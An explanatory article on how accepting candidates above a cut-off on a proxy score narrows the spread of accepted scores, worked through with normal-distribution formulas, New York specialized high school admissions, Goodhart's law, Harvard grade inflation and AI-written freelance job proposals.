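# How selecting on a proxy score narrows the spread of that score among the accepted items

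## Targets, proxy scores and cut-offs

A proxy score is a measurable number used in place of a quality that is hard to observe. Selecting on it means accepting candidates whose score reaches a set level. Schools admit pupils on exam marks, employers shortlist applicants on aptitude tests, and developers of language models keep the answers that an automatic scorer rates highest. The accepted candidates' scores usually vary much less than those of the whole field, but the candidates can still differ a good deal in the quality the selector wanted. This matters whenever someone uses the score again to rank the accepted candidates or choose among them.

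### An admissions test in New York

Eight of New York City's specialized high schools, including Stuyvesant and Bronx Science, admit students solely on their Specialized High Schools Admissions Test (SHSAT) scores. According to NYC Public Schools' *Specialized High Schools*, the city starts with the highest score and works down, offering each student a seat at the school they ranked highest among those with room left. A school's lowest qualifying score is the score of the last student to get in before it fills up. For ninth-grade entry in 2026, that was 561 at Stuyvesant, 525 at Bronx Science and 495 at the Brooklyn Latin School. About 26,100 eighth graders took the test for that round and about 4,000, or roughly 15%, received offers, according to Gothamist's *Just 3 Black students admitted to NYC's elite Stuyvesant High School*.

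Feinman (2008), in *High Stakes, but Low Validity*, analysed individual results from the 2005 and 2006 tests. The maths and verbal sections were each scored from 20 to about 370, so totals could range from 40 to about 740. About half of the students with offers had cleared the cut-off of a school they wanted by 20 points or less. Another 2,600 to 2,700 students each year missed such a cut-off by no more than 20 points. The test's standard error of measurement, the typical distance between a student's score and the average that student would get over many sittings, was 20.4 points.

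Students with these bunched scores went on to earn different grades. Gotham Gazette grouped Stuyvesant students by their grade average at the school and compared the groups' admission scores. Only the group with grades above 95 had much higher scores than the rest, although seventh-grade marks rose steadily from group to group. Taylor, in *Policy Implications of a Predictive Validity Study*, followed students at three of the schools and found that those admitted through the Discovery programme, which takes low-income students who scored below the cut-off, earned grades equal to those of regularly admitted students. Discovery also gives its students a summer of extra teaching, so their success is only partly evidence about the test.

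### Target, proxy score and error

The quality actually wanted is the *target*, written V. The measurable score used to select is the *proxy score*, U. Whatever part of the proxy score is not the target is the *error*, X:

U = V + X

In an exam, the error X includes lucky guesses, a bad night's sleep, and questions that happen to suit some students better than others. Its size depends on the selector's target. X is fairly small if the target is the skill that the test measures, but if the target is performance in high school, X also includes every way in which test skill and school performance differ. Feinman complained that New York City's education department had not said what the SHSAT was supposed to predict.

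The *cut-off*, or bar, is the score c that a candidate must reach to be accepted. The *acceptance rate* p is the share of candidates who reach it, so a higher cut-off means a lower p.

The *variance* of a set of scores measures their spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, gives the typical distance from the mean in the same units as the scores. College Board's *SAT Suite of Assessments Annual Report* (2025) explains that the standard deviation is smaller when scores cluster tightly, as in a relatively homogeneous group. For the SHSAT, Feinman gives a reliability of 0.95, meaning that 95% of the variance in scores reflects real differences in the tested skill. In classical test theory, the standard error of measurement equals the standard deviation times the square root of one minus the reliability. With a standard error of 20.4 points,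 the standard deviation across all test takers can be estimated as 20.4/√0.05, or about 91 points. Half of the students with offers had therefore scored less than a quarter of a standard deviation above a cut-off.

The *remaining variance share*, k, is the variance of the proxy score among accepted items divided by its variance among all candidates. A k of 1 means no narrowing, which is roughly what happens when the selector ignores the score. *Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range* describes a psychology department that admitted doctoral students without regard to the Graduate Record Examination, a standard test for graduate study. The 204 applicants and the 138 students who enrolled had essentially identical standard deviations on the test. Law schools, by contrast, do use the Law School Admission Test to select students. *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results*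 (2026), from LSAC, the council that runs the test, notes that scores vary more among test takers than among applicants, and more among applicants than among the students who enrol.

*Correlation*, written ρ, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. It equals the covariance (the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations.

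### The running example

One artificial case makes it possible to follow the arithmetic from start to finish. Suppose that V and X each follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that they are independent, so that knowing a candidate's target tells one nothing about the error in that candidate's score. The variances of independent quantities add, and the sum of two independent normal quantities is again normal. Hence U is normal with mean 0 and

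Var(U) = Var(V) + Var(X) = 1 + 1 = 2

which makes its standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. Because X is independent of V, the covariance of U with V is just the variance of V, which is 1. The correlation between proxy score and target is therefore

ρ = 1/(√2 × 1) ≈ 0.71

The selector accepts the top 10% of candidates by U. On a normal curve that puts the cut-off 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, at a score of about 1.81.

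A correlation of 0.71 lies between the figures for two actual tests. SHSAT scores have a reliability of 0.95, which implies that they correlate at about 0.97 with the skill they measure. The correlation is lower for a target that the test measures less directly. LSAC estimates that, among applicants, the correlation between LSAT scores and first-year grades averages 0.60 across law schools.

Independence and normality are assumptions, and real scores can break either. Some students can afford tutoring that raises their marks more than their skill. If those students are already stronger or weaker than average, error and target are no longer independent. Heavy-tailed scores, in which extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, behave differently under a cut-off.

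### Three meanings of "inflation"

People say that a score is inflated when they mean quite different things, and the differences affect the arithmetic.

*Noise inflation* is the factor by which error makes the proxy score's variance exceed the target's, Var(U)/Var(V). In the running example it is 2. When error is independent of the target, the covariance of U and V equals Var(V), so

ρ² = Var(V)²/(Var(U) × Var(V)) = Var(V)/Var(U)

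and noise inflation is 1/ρ². It is also the inverse of what test designers call reliability. For the SHSAT that gives 1/0.95, or about 1.05, with the tested skill as the target. Feinman thought the reported reliability was probably an upper bound, in which case 1.05 is a lower bound. Noise inflation concerns spread only, and independent error that averages zero leaves the average score where it was.

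*Score inflation* is a rise in scores without a matching rise in the target. Feinman found that the SHSAT's scoring made this possible. An extra correct answer added more points near the top of each section's scale than in the middle, and the city summed the two section scores. On one version of the 2005 test, a student at the 97th percentile in maths and only the 57th in verbal got a total of 508, while a student at about the 85th percentile in both got 507. Some expensive tutors knew this and told pupils to put their time into their stronger section. A pupil who did so could gain points without becoming more able overall. The city had no study to support the possible argument that such schools should look for lopsided talent. If every candidate gains the same ten points, the average rises by ten and the variance doesn't change, so score inflation can occur without any change in noise inflation.

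The *selection gap* is the average error among accepted items, E[X | U ≥ c]. When error averages zero among all candidates, the selection gap is the average amount by which accepted items' scores exceed their targets. It can appear without any cheating or coaching. A candidate can reach a high cut-off through a high target, a positive error or some of each, so positive errors are overrepresented in the accepted group. If the selector accepted everyone, the gap would be zero.

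### Measuring selection pressure

*Selection pressure* is how strongly a selector chooses on the proxy score. The simplest measure of it is the acceptance rate. Accepting 10% of items applies more pressure than accepting half. When the selector keeps only one winner, the number of candidates can be used as the measure.

Writers on AI often measure selection pressure in *bits* instead. The unit goes back to a proposal about intelligence. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) suggested taking the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then the base-two logarithm of its inverse. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and the result is 2 bits. For a cut-off, the share is the acceptance rate p, so the pressure is log₂(1/p).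 Accepting 10% gives about 3.3 bits, and New York's 15% gives about 2.7. Stuyvesant, where only the top 4.5% to 5% of scorers qualified in 2005 and 2006, comes to a little over 4.

Each further bit of selection halves the accepted share, and bits from successive rounds on the same score add up. Keeping the top half and then the top fifth of those applies 1 + 2.3 bits, or about 3.3 in total, and selects the same items as keeping the top tenth in one round.

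*How to measure optimisation power* questions what a million random tries would be when the measure assigns 19.9 bits to a one-in-a-million result. This is a fair question about intelligence in general, where nobody has a list of all possible outcomes, but it matters much less for a cut-off, where the candidates are the list. A more relevant caution is that Yudkowsky ranked outcomes by how much the chooser prefers them, whereas a cut-off ranks candidates by proxy score. The 3.3 bits in the running example therefore measure selection on U, and the resulting selection on V is weaker.

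### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about selecting on proxies comes from the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" to control something. The popular version, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeat in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here "target" means U, the number people aim at, not the quality they want.

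Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the law covers at least four separate mechanisms, a claim he restated in MIRI's *New paper* (2018). The paper in question, by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, works them out in more detail:

- *Regressional*: choosing on an imperfect proxy also chooses for error.
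- *Extremal*: strong selection reaches a region where the proxy and the goal no longer relate as they did in ordinary cases.
- *Causal*: the selector intervenes in the system, and the intervention itself breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- *Adversarial*: other people or agents, with goals of their own, act in ways that break the link.

Manheim and Garrabrant's formal model uses a cut-off on a proxy. A "regulator" who can observe a metric M but not the goal G picks a threshold c and permits only states of the world in which M is at least c. For the regressional kind, they set M equal to G plus normally distributed noise, which is U = V + X in different notation. They hold that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact metric. They also point out that selection pressure doesn't require a hard threshold, since a process may make some states more likely without ruling the others out.

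The threshold alone is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects, while causal effects require an intervention and adversarial effects require other agents. The selection gap is a regressional effect, and the New York tutors' advice is closer to an adversarial one. Narrowed spread, which is not on the list, does not depend on the proxy being faulty. A cut-off on a perfect measure of a normally distributed target would also narrow the spread of the accepted scores.

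In the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" of Wang and colleagues, "compression" means that AI training reduces the objective to a simple score, which can be the same for sound and unsound behaviour. This is different from selection narrowing the spread of scores.

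## How a cut-off narrows the spread of a normally distributed score

For a normally distributed score, the acceptance rate alone determines k, the share of the variance that remains after selection. Accepting the top half leaves about 36% of the variance, and accepting the top tenth leaves about 17%. These figures don't depend on the score's mean, its scale, or the mix of target and error that makes it up.

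### The mean and variance above the bar

The derivation is easiest when scores are measured in standard deviations from the mean of all candidates. If that mean is μ and the standard deviation is σ, a candidate with proxy score U has the standardised score Z = (U − μ)/σ, and the cut-off c becomes a = (c − μ)/σ. In the running example, a is 1.28.

The height of the standard bell curve at z is its density, φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). The area under the curve to the left of z, Φ(z), is the share of candidates who score below z. With a cut-off at a, the acceptance rate is therefore p = 1 − Φ(a).

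A cut-off removes the part of the normal curve to the left of a. The remaining part has area p, and dividing its height by p brings the area back to 1. The scores of accepted items have density φ(z)/p above a and zero below it, which statisticians call a truncated normal distribution.

The mean follows from a property of the bell curve: its slope at z is −zφ(z). Integrating zφ(z) from the bar upwards therefore gives the curve's total fall from a to the far tail, which is φ(a). Dividing by the acceptance rate gives the average standardised score of the accepted items:

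E[Z | Z ≥ a] = φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)) = λ

λ is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the area under the curve beyond it. In the score's own units, selection raises the mean by λσ.

The variance also requires the average of Z². Integration by parts gives

∫ₐ^∞ z²φ(z) dz = aφ(a) + 1 − Φ(a)

and dividing by 1 − Φ(a) turns this into 1 + aλ. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

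k = 1 + aλ − λ² = 1 − λ(λ − a)

Standardised scores have variance 1 among all candidates, so their variance among the accepted candidates, k, is also the share of the variance that remains. In the original units, the accepted scores have variance kσ².

Both factors in λ(λ − a) are positive. λ is a height divided by an area, and λ − a is the distance from the bar up to the accepted average, which lies above the bar because every accepted score does. So k is less than 1, and it is more than 0 because the accepted scores still differ. *Limited Dependent Variables*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, states the same theorem and writes δ for the removed share λ(λ − a).

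Animal breeders also use this formula, in a notation that is easy to misread. In *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance*, from lecture notes by Dekkers, k is the share of variance removed, so a k of 0.83 means that a share of 0.17 remains.

In the running example φ(1.28) is about 0.1755 and p is 0.1, so λ is 1.755 and

k = 1 − 1.755 × (1.755 − 1.282) ≈ 0.17

The mean proxy score rises from 0 to 2.48. The variance falls from 2 to 0.34, and the standard deviation from 1.41 to 0.58.

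### What each acceptance rate leaves

| Acceptance rate p | Cut-off a | Accepted mean λ | Mean above bar λ − a | Remaining variance share k | Remaining standard deviation √k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.282 | 0.195 | 1.477 | 0.712 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.363 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.842 | 1.400 | 0.558 | 0.219 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 1.282 | 1.755 | 0.473 | 0.169 | 0.41 |
| 1% | 2.326 | 2.665 | 0.339 | 0.097 | 0.31 |
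| 0.1% | 3.090 | 3.367 | 0.277 | 0.068 | 0.26 |

The values of λ match those in Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*, a breeding table that lists them as "selection intensities". The 50% row is easy to check by hand. With the cut-off at the mean, a is 0 and λ is 2φ(0), or √(2/π), so k is 1 − 2/π, or 0.363.

Rejecting the lower half of a normally distributed score removes nearly two thirds of its variance, because most of the variance comes from the difference between the means of the two halves. The upper half averages 0.798 standard deviations above the overall mean, and the lower half averages the same distance below it. That difference contributes 0.798², or 0.637, to the total variance of 1. The other 0.363 is the variance within each half, which is the same for both by symmetry, so the accepted half has a variance of 0.363.

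Even rejecting only the lowest-scoring tenth of candidates removes 29% of the score's variance, because variance is the average squared distance from the mean and those candidates lie far from it.

Further rounds of selection reduce the variance much less than the first. Keeping the best tenth takes k from 1 to 0.17. Keeping the best tenth of those, which is 1% of the original field, takes it to 0.097, and a third such round takes it to 0.068. The third round rejects nine in ten of the remaining items but removes less than 3% of the original variance. That is still 30% of the variance that was left, so a selector who looks only at the finalists would notice the change.

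As the cut-off a rises, the accepted mean λ rises more slowly, so the gap between them narrows. The derivative of λ with respect to a is λ(λ − a), which is also the share of the variance that the cut-off removes. At a 10% acceptance rate, raising the cut-off by 0.1 standard deviations raises the accepted mean by only about 0.083 standard deviations.

### Why accepted scores crowd the bar

Above the mean, the bell curve falls as scores rise, and for some distance it falls more steeply the further out one goes. What matters for the accepted group is the proportional fall. At t standard deviations above the bar, the density relative to its height at the bar is

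φ(a + t)/φ(a) = e^(−at − t²/2)

With the bar at the mean, this ratio is still 0.61 at one standard deviation above the bar. With the running example's bar, it is 0.47 at half a standard deviation above the bar and 0.17 at one. High scores are still possible, but candidates who only just reach the bar greatly outnumber those who get them.

In the running example, half of the accepted items lie within 0.36 standard deviations of the bar, with proxy scores between 1.81 and 2.33. Only one in ten lies more than about 1.05 standard deviations above the bar. The middle half of the accepted group spans 0.52 standard deviations, compared with 1.35 for the middle half of all candidates. The accepted distribution is also lopsided, with a steep edge at the bar and a thinning tail to the right.

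New York's admissions test allows a rough comparison. If scores were normally distributed with the estimated standard deviation of 91 points, and a single cut-off admitted 15% of test takers, half of those admitted would score within 37 points of the cut-off. In Feinman's data, half scored within 20 points. The schools' use of several cut-offs probably explains much of the difference, since a student who scores well above one cut-off may be only just above a higher one.

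### Very high bars

The same density ratio shows how k behaves when the bar is very high. When a is large, e^(−at) has become tiny before t is large enough for t²/2 to matter. The accepted scores' distances above the bar then follow, approximately, the density ae^(−at). This is an exponential distribution, with mean 1/a and variance 1/a². Hence

k ≈ 1/a²

The acceptance rate can replace a. For a high bar the area beyond it is close to φ(a)/a, so

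ln(1/p) ≈ a²/2 + ln(a√(2π))

The first term on the right grows much faster than the second. Keeping only the first gives a² ≈ 2 ln(1/p), and therefore

k ≈ 1/(2 ln(1/p))

Both approximations become exact as the acceptance rate approaches zero, but they differ at ordinary rates. At 0.1%, the true k is 0.068, while 1/a² gives 0.105, which is far too large, and 1/(2 ln(1/p)) gives 0.072. The second formula is closer because 1/a² overstates k and 2 ln(1/p) overstates a², so the two errors partly cancel. At one in a million, the second formula gives 0.036 against a true value of about 0.035. At 10%, it gives 0.22 against 0.17, so the exact formula is preferable there.

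Extreme selection narrows the spread slowly because the remaining variance depends on the logarithm of the acceptance rate. In bits, the approximation is k ≈ 0.72/bits. Going from 10 bits to 20 therefore halves the remaining variance, but it requires accepting about one candidate in a million instead of one in a thousand.

### Evenly spread scores

The slow decline is a property of the normal curve's tail. A uniform score, one that is equally likely to fall anywhere between a lowest and a highest value, narrows much faster. A uniform distribution of width w has variance w²/12. Accepting the top share p leaves another uniform distribution, of width pw and variance p²w²/12, so

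k = p²

*Limited Dependent Variables* gives the example of a score distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Accepting only scores above one third reduces the variance from 1/12 to 1/27. The new variance is 4/9 of the original, which is the square of the fraction accepted, two thirds.

| Acceptance rate | k, normal score | k, uniform score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.363 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.219 | 0.04 |
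| 10% | 0.169 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.097 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.068 | 0.000001 |

When 50% of items are accepted, uniform and normal scores keep fairly similar shares of their variance, but at 1% the normal score keeps almost a thousand times as large a share. This is because a uniform score has a maximum, so raising the cut-off shrinks the range that accepted scores can take, whereas a normal score has no upper limit. An exponential score, which has a fatter tail than a normal one, keeps all its variance however high the cut-off.

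The amount of narrowing therefore depends on the scale of the score, even when the selector accepts exactly the same items. Percentile ranks are uniformly distributed by construction, apart from ties. If a selector converts normal scores to percentiles and accepts the top tenth, k is 0.01 in percentiles and 0.17 in the original scores. Any report of how much selection narrowed the scores needs to specify the scale.

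Incomes show the same dependence. The textbook chapter discusses a 1987 *New York Post* article that put the typical income of United States households earning at least $100,000, the top 2%, at $142,000. Treating that figure as an average and assuming that the logarithm of income is normal, the chapter calculates a mean of $25,554 for all households, compared with an official figure of about $25,000. Under the same fitted curve, the variance of log income among the top 2% is only 11% of the variance among all households. In dollars, however, their standard deviation is roughly double that of all households, because the distribution has a heavy tail.

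### Soft bars

Many selectors don't apply a cut-off exactly. An interviewer may pass a slightly weak candidate on a good day, or a committee may weigh something besides the score. The chance of acceptance then rises gradually with the score instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a single point.

Suppose the selector adds independent normal noise to each standardised score and applies a sharp bar to the result. *Limited Dependent Variables* gives the variance of one normal quantity after a cut on another that correlates with it. Applied here, the theorem gives

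k = 1 − r²λ(λ − a)

where r is the correlation between the original score and the noisy one, and a and λ come from the overall acceptance rate. If the noise has the same variance as the score, r² is one half. Accepting 10% then leaves a k of 0.58, compared with 0.17 for a sharp bar, and raises the mean score by 1.24 standard deviations, compared with 1.755. However strict this selector becomes, k can't fall below 1 − r², which here is a half.

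Part of that difference arises because noise weakens selection on the original score. A fairer comparison holds the rise in the mean constant. *Some relations between different characteristics of selection* (Shnol and Kondrashov, 1994) proves that, among forms of directional natural selection that raise a measurable trait's mean equally, strict truncation leaves the least variance. Consistent with this, a sharp bar that accepts about 26% of candidates raises the mean by about 1.24, as the noisy selector does, but leaves a k of only 0.25.

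A chance of acceptance that rises with the score doesn't guarantee a narrower spread. Suppose a school admits everyone in the top 1% on an exam, then fills about the same number of places by lottery among all the other candidates. A higher score never lowers a candidate's chance of admission, but the admitted group combines very high scorers with ordinary ones, so the variance of its exam scores is about 2.3 times that of all candidates.

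Selection is sure to narrow the spread of a normal score if the acceptance probability is *log-concave*, meaning that its logarithm never curves upward, and if that logarithm isn't a straight line. The logarithm of the standard normal density curves downward at a constant rate of 1. Selection multiplies this density by the acceptance probability, which adds their logarithms, so a log-concave probability can't reduce the downward curvature. *Fast Score-Based Sampling via Log-Concave Reductions* (2025) derives from the Brascamp–Lieb inequality that a density whose logarithm curves downward at a rate of at least m everywhere has a variance of at most 1/m. Here m is 1, so selection can't raise the variance above its original value of 1.

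*Testing Convex Truncation* (2023) gives a version of this result for normal scores that also covers sharp cut-offs. The common S-shaped acceptance curves, including the logistic curve and the one that normal noise produces, are log-concave. The acceptance curve for the school's lottery is not log-concave, because it jumps from one positive probability to a higher one.

The straight-line case is the boundary between narrowing and widening the spread. If the chance of acceptance is proportional to e^(βz), for some positive β, the accepted scores are still normally distributed with variance 1, but their mean is higher by β. Since no probability can exceed 1, an actual selector can only approximate this rule, up to some very high score.

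### A fixed number from a small pool

The formula for k applies to a cut-off set in advance or to a very large pool. When a selector fills ten places from fifty applicants, the cut-off is the tenth-best applicant's score, which would be different with another fifty applicants. Hill's earlier paper, *On the theory of artificial selection in finite populations*, makes this distinction for breeding, where the truncation point can be constant in an infinite population but is a random variable in a finite one.

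A finite pool has only a small effect on averages. Hill (1998), in *A note on the theory of artificial selection in finite populations*, takes from standard tables a selection intensity of 1.372 for the best 10 of 50. Accepting 20% of an unlimited pool gives an intensity of 1.400.

We can work out the effect on the variance by conditioning on the best rejected score. Given that score, the accepted scores behave like independent draws from the part of the normal curve above it. Averaging k over the possible positions of the best rejected score gives an expected sample variance of about 0.23 for the ten accepted scores, compared with 0.22 for the unlimited pool. The sample variance here divides by nine.

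The variance of an individual group is much less predictable. The cut-off moves by about 0.2 standard deviations from one pool of fifty to the next, and ten scores give only a rough estimate of a variance. A group with half the expected variance, or 1.5 times as much, would not be unusual. If only one item is accepted, the group has no spread, and scores can vary only between the winners of repeated searches.

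When the pool is large, chance differences between one year's candidates and the next have little effect on the cut-off. If New York filled all its places from one ranking of 26,100 normally distributed scores, these differences would typically shift the cut-off by less than a point.

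## How score inflation changes the narrowing

For a normal score, k depends only on the acceptance rate, so inflation that leaves the scores normal can change k only by changing that rate. Whether it does depends on the selector's rule. A school with 800 places fills them whatever the applicants' scores are, so its bar moves and its acceptance rate stays the same. A licensing exam has a fixed pass mark, so the number of passes varies instead.

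### More error in the score

Suppose the target's variance stays at 1 and the error variance grows. If a selector always accepts the top 10%, k stays at 0.17, but the spread of the accepted scores in raw points grows. Doubling the noise inflation doubles the variance of both the accepted scores and the whole pool.

If the bar is fixed instead, noise also changes k. For example, a bar at 2 is two standard deviations of the target above the mean. With noise inflation N, the scores have a standard deviation of √N, so the same bar is only 2/√N of their standard deviations above the mean, and more candidates clear it.

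| Noise inflation | Acceptance rate, bar at 2 | k, bar at 2 | Accepted variance, bar at 2 | Accepted variance, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 7.9% | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 15.9% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

As the noise grows without limit, the acceptance rate approaches 50% and k approaches 0.36, the values for a bar at the mean. If the bar is below the mean, noise lowers both values instead. With a bar at −2, 97.7% of candidates pass when the score is perfect and 84.1% pass when noise inflation is 4, while k falls from 0.89 to 0.63.

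### One bar for two groups

Applying the same cutoff to every group affects the groups differently if their scores contain different amounts of error. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies two groups with the same normal distribution of quality. The selector sees an unbiased estimate of each candidate's quality, but the estimates are noisier for one group. For instance, college recruiters may judge applicants from their own country's schools more accurately than applicants from abroad. The selector doesn't know how noisy either group's estimates are.

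Emelianov and colleagues prove that a common cutoff accepts a larger share of the noisier group than of the other group when fewer than half of all candidates get in, and a smaller share when more than half do.

Suppose half the candidates have perfect scores and the other half have scores with a noise inflation of 4. With a bar at 2, the selector accepts 2.3% of the first group and 15.9% of the second, or 9.1% overall. Seven in eight accepted candidates therefore come from the group with less reliable scores, and the accepted candidates' targets average 0.96. If the selector instead takes the top 9.1% of each group, the average rises to 1.35.

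Emelianov and colleagues show that equal acceptance rates always raise average quality in their model, except at 50% acceptance, where the two rules select the same candidates. A selector who knew the noise levels could raise it further by ranking candidates by expected target. When the mean is zero, a candidate's expected target is the score divided by the noise inflation, so a score of 2 gives an expected target of 2 in the accurately scored group but only 0.5 in the noisy one. In this example, ranking by expected target swaps the two acceptance rates, to 15.9% of the accurately scored group and 2.3% of the noisy one, and raises the average target to 1.48.

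These results assume that the groups are equally good and that neither group's scores are biased. If the selection only produces a shortlist and a second stage reveals true quality, equal rates can lower the final quality for shortlists of intermediate length. They still help when the shortlist is barely longer than the number of places or includes a large share of the candidates.

### The same rise for everyone

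If every candidate gains the same number of points and the selector keeps the acceptance rate fixed, the bar rises by the same amount. The same candidates get in, and k doesn't change.

If the bar is fixed, raising every score by the same amount has the same effect on who gets in as lowering the bar by that amount. In the running example, where the bar is at 1.81, raising every score by 1 leaves the bar 0.57 standard deviations above the new mean. The acceptance rate rises from 10% to about 28%, and k rises from 0.17 to 0.26. The average accepted score rises by only 0.21, from 2.48 to 2.69, because many of the newly accepted candidates are just above the bar.

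If every candidate's target rose by 1, the scores would be the same as under this inflation. The pass rate and the spread among those who pass would increase either way, so another measure of the target is needed to tell whether the candidates got better or the scores got easier to earn.

In practice, inflation raises some candidates' scores more than others. If these differences are unrelated to the target, they are additional error and add to noise inflation.

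### Scores lifted to the bar

Candidates just below the bar have the most to gain from extra points if they know where it is. Suppose that in the running example everyone within half a score standard deviation below the bar, between 1.11 and 1.81, raises their score to exactly 1.81. The acceptance rate rises from 10% to about 22%, and 54% of the accepted group have the same score.

The accepted scores now have about 0.13 of the variance that all candidates' scores had before the lifting. The lifting raises the overall variance by 7%, so the share is 0.125 when measured against the variance after lifting. If the selector had instead lowered the bar to admit the same candidates with their original scores, the share k would have been 0.23. The spread shrinks here as the acceptance rate doubles, although accepting more candidates normally widens it.

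The extra narrowing also occurs without ties. If the same candidates each add half a standard deviation to their scores, they end up spread over the half standard deviation above the bar. The accepted variance then falls even further, to about 0.10 of the original, because these scores are closer to the accepted group's average than scores exactly at the bar would be.

Such lifting leaves traces in a histogram of all the scores, including the rejected ones. Without it, the number of candidates changes smoothly across the bar. In a pool of 10,000 with a 10% bar, about 187 would score within a tenth of a standard deviation below the bar and 164 within a tenth above it. If one in five candidates in the half-standard-deviation band below the bar lifted their scores to it, the counts would be about 150 and 399. Chance would typically move a count of 164 by only about 13.

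A jump of that size is good evidence that someone adjusted scores to the bar, but it doesn't show who, because graders who round up near misses produce the same pattern as candidates who gain a few extra points. If the bar is a round number, the jump has to be compared with any at other round numbers, since scores may cluster at all of them. Candidates who overshoot, or who resit until they pass, may leave too few scores below the bar without creating a spike at it.

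A selector who notices inflated scores piled up at the cut-off can raise the cut-off just above them and recover the original top 10%. This works until candidates learn the new cut-off. They can aim less precisely when the cut-off depends on everyone's scores, as it does at New York's specialized high schools, though the previous year's figure gives them a rough idea.

### Marks that reach a ceiling

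A minimum score for acceptance narrows the spread of accepted scores by removing the low ones. Grade inflation on a scale with a maximum also narrows the spread, but it does so across the whole group and without rejecting anyone, because the best members all get the same mark.

At Harvard College, A grades rose from 24% of all grades in 2005 to 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025, according to Claybaugh (2025) in *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the share fell to 53% in autumn 2025. In philosophy courses, however, the share rose from 62% in 2024–25 to 66% the year after, up from 30% a decade earlier, according to Rinard (2026) in *I Voted for the Cap on A’s*.

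Adding the same amount to every mark reduces the variance of the marks only if there is a ceiling. Suppose the quality of students' work is normally distributed and marks follow it exactly up to a maximum. If 24% of marks are at the maximum, the marks have 64% of the variance they would have without a ceiling. Adding slightly less than one standard deviation to every mark raises the share at the maximum to 60% and leaves only about a quarter of the variance there would be without a ceiling. Real grades come in coarse steps, so these figures illustrate the effect and don't estimate it for Harvard.

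The arithmetic is the same whether standards slipped or the work improved. Claybaugh found that nearly all the faculty surveyed were seriously concerned about grading and thought grades no longer matched the quality of the work. Students, however, reported spending 6.30 hours outside class on each course in spring 2025, up from 5.55 ten years before.

Accepted candidates can still be ranked when their scores are close together, but score inflation can leave many of them tied at the maximum. An employer who wants the top tenth of a class can't identify it from marks if 60% have the same top mark. Averaging over many courses helps only a little when most marks are A's. The grade average needed for Harvard's highest honours reached 3.989 out of 4 in 2025. *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026), by Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading, reports that eligibility now depends on the fifth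 decimal place, and that small differences near 4.0 reflect random noise in grading more than real differences in performance.

The subcommittee recommended awarding honours by students' average percentile rank within their courses. Raising all marks equally doesn't change these ranks unless it creates ties. If 60% of a class get A's, those students all get the same percentile rank, about 0.70, so the subcommittee also wanted instructors to submit the underlying scores.

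Harvard will cap A's in most courses at 20% of students plus four, officially from autumn 2027, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (2026). Because of the extra four per course, the subcommittee expected A's to make up about 34% of grades overall. The cap doesn't cover A-minuses. Almost 85% of letter grades were an A or A-minus when the subcommittee wrote, and if that share holds, about half of all grades will be A-minuses. The cap would then separate the best students from the rest, but many of the rest would share the same grade of A-minus.

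### Job applications written with AI

Scores can spread out as they inflate. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to score written proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each proposal engaged with the job post. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the scores averaged 5.16, with a standard deviation of 2.96. From late March to July 2024, they averaged 7.50, with a standard deviation of 4.63, so the variance more than doubled.

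The scores nevertheless became less informative to employers. Before ChatGPT, a proposal score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26. In the later period, it helped only as much as lowering the bid by about $15. Higher scores also stopped predicting which hired workers would complete the job successfully.

Uneven use of AI probably explains part of the wider spread. Among workers who spent one minute on a proposal, the fitted score was 11.2 with the platform's AI writing tool and 7.7 without it. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to score higher, but among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer tended to score lower. This looks like noise inflation, since the spread is wider and the score is less closely linked to ability. A selector who accepted a fixed share of these proposals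 could see their scores vary widely and still learn little from the variation.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the tool's launch in April 2023 using 5.8 million bids on the same platform. They measured tailoring, or how closely the wording of each cover letter matched the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and access to it most helped workers whose earlier letters had matched least. The relationship between tailoring and callbacks, meaning private messages from the employer, weakened by 52%. Tailoring had accounted for only 0.028% of the otherwise unexplained variation in callbacks, and that share fell by 64%. Employers gave 22% more weight to workers' reputation scores when choosing whom to contact.

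Narrower differences between letters could have weakened the relationship even if employers read them as before. Cui and colleagues checked this by dividing letters into ten bands, using the same boundaries before and after the tool's launch. The advantage of a well-tailored letter over a poorly tailored one shrank in every band, so the narrower differences can't be the whole explanation. The value of tailoring also fell by 36% for letters written without the tool, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and they seem to have discounted tailored letters in general.

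The tool narrowed the gaps between workers, but the spread of tailoring across individual letters probably grew. Its standard deviation was 0.135 before the launch and 0.164 over the whole period.

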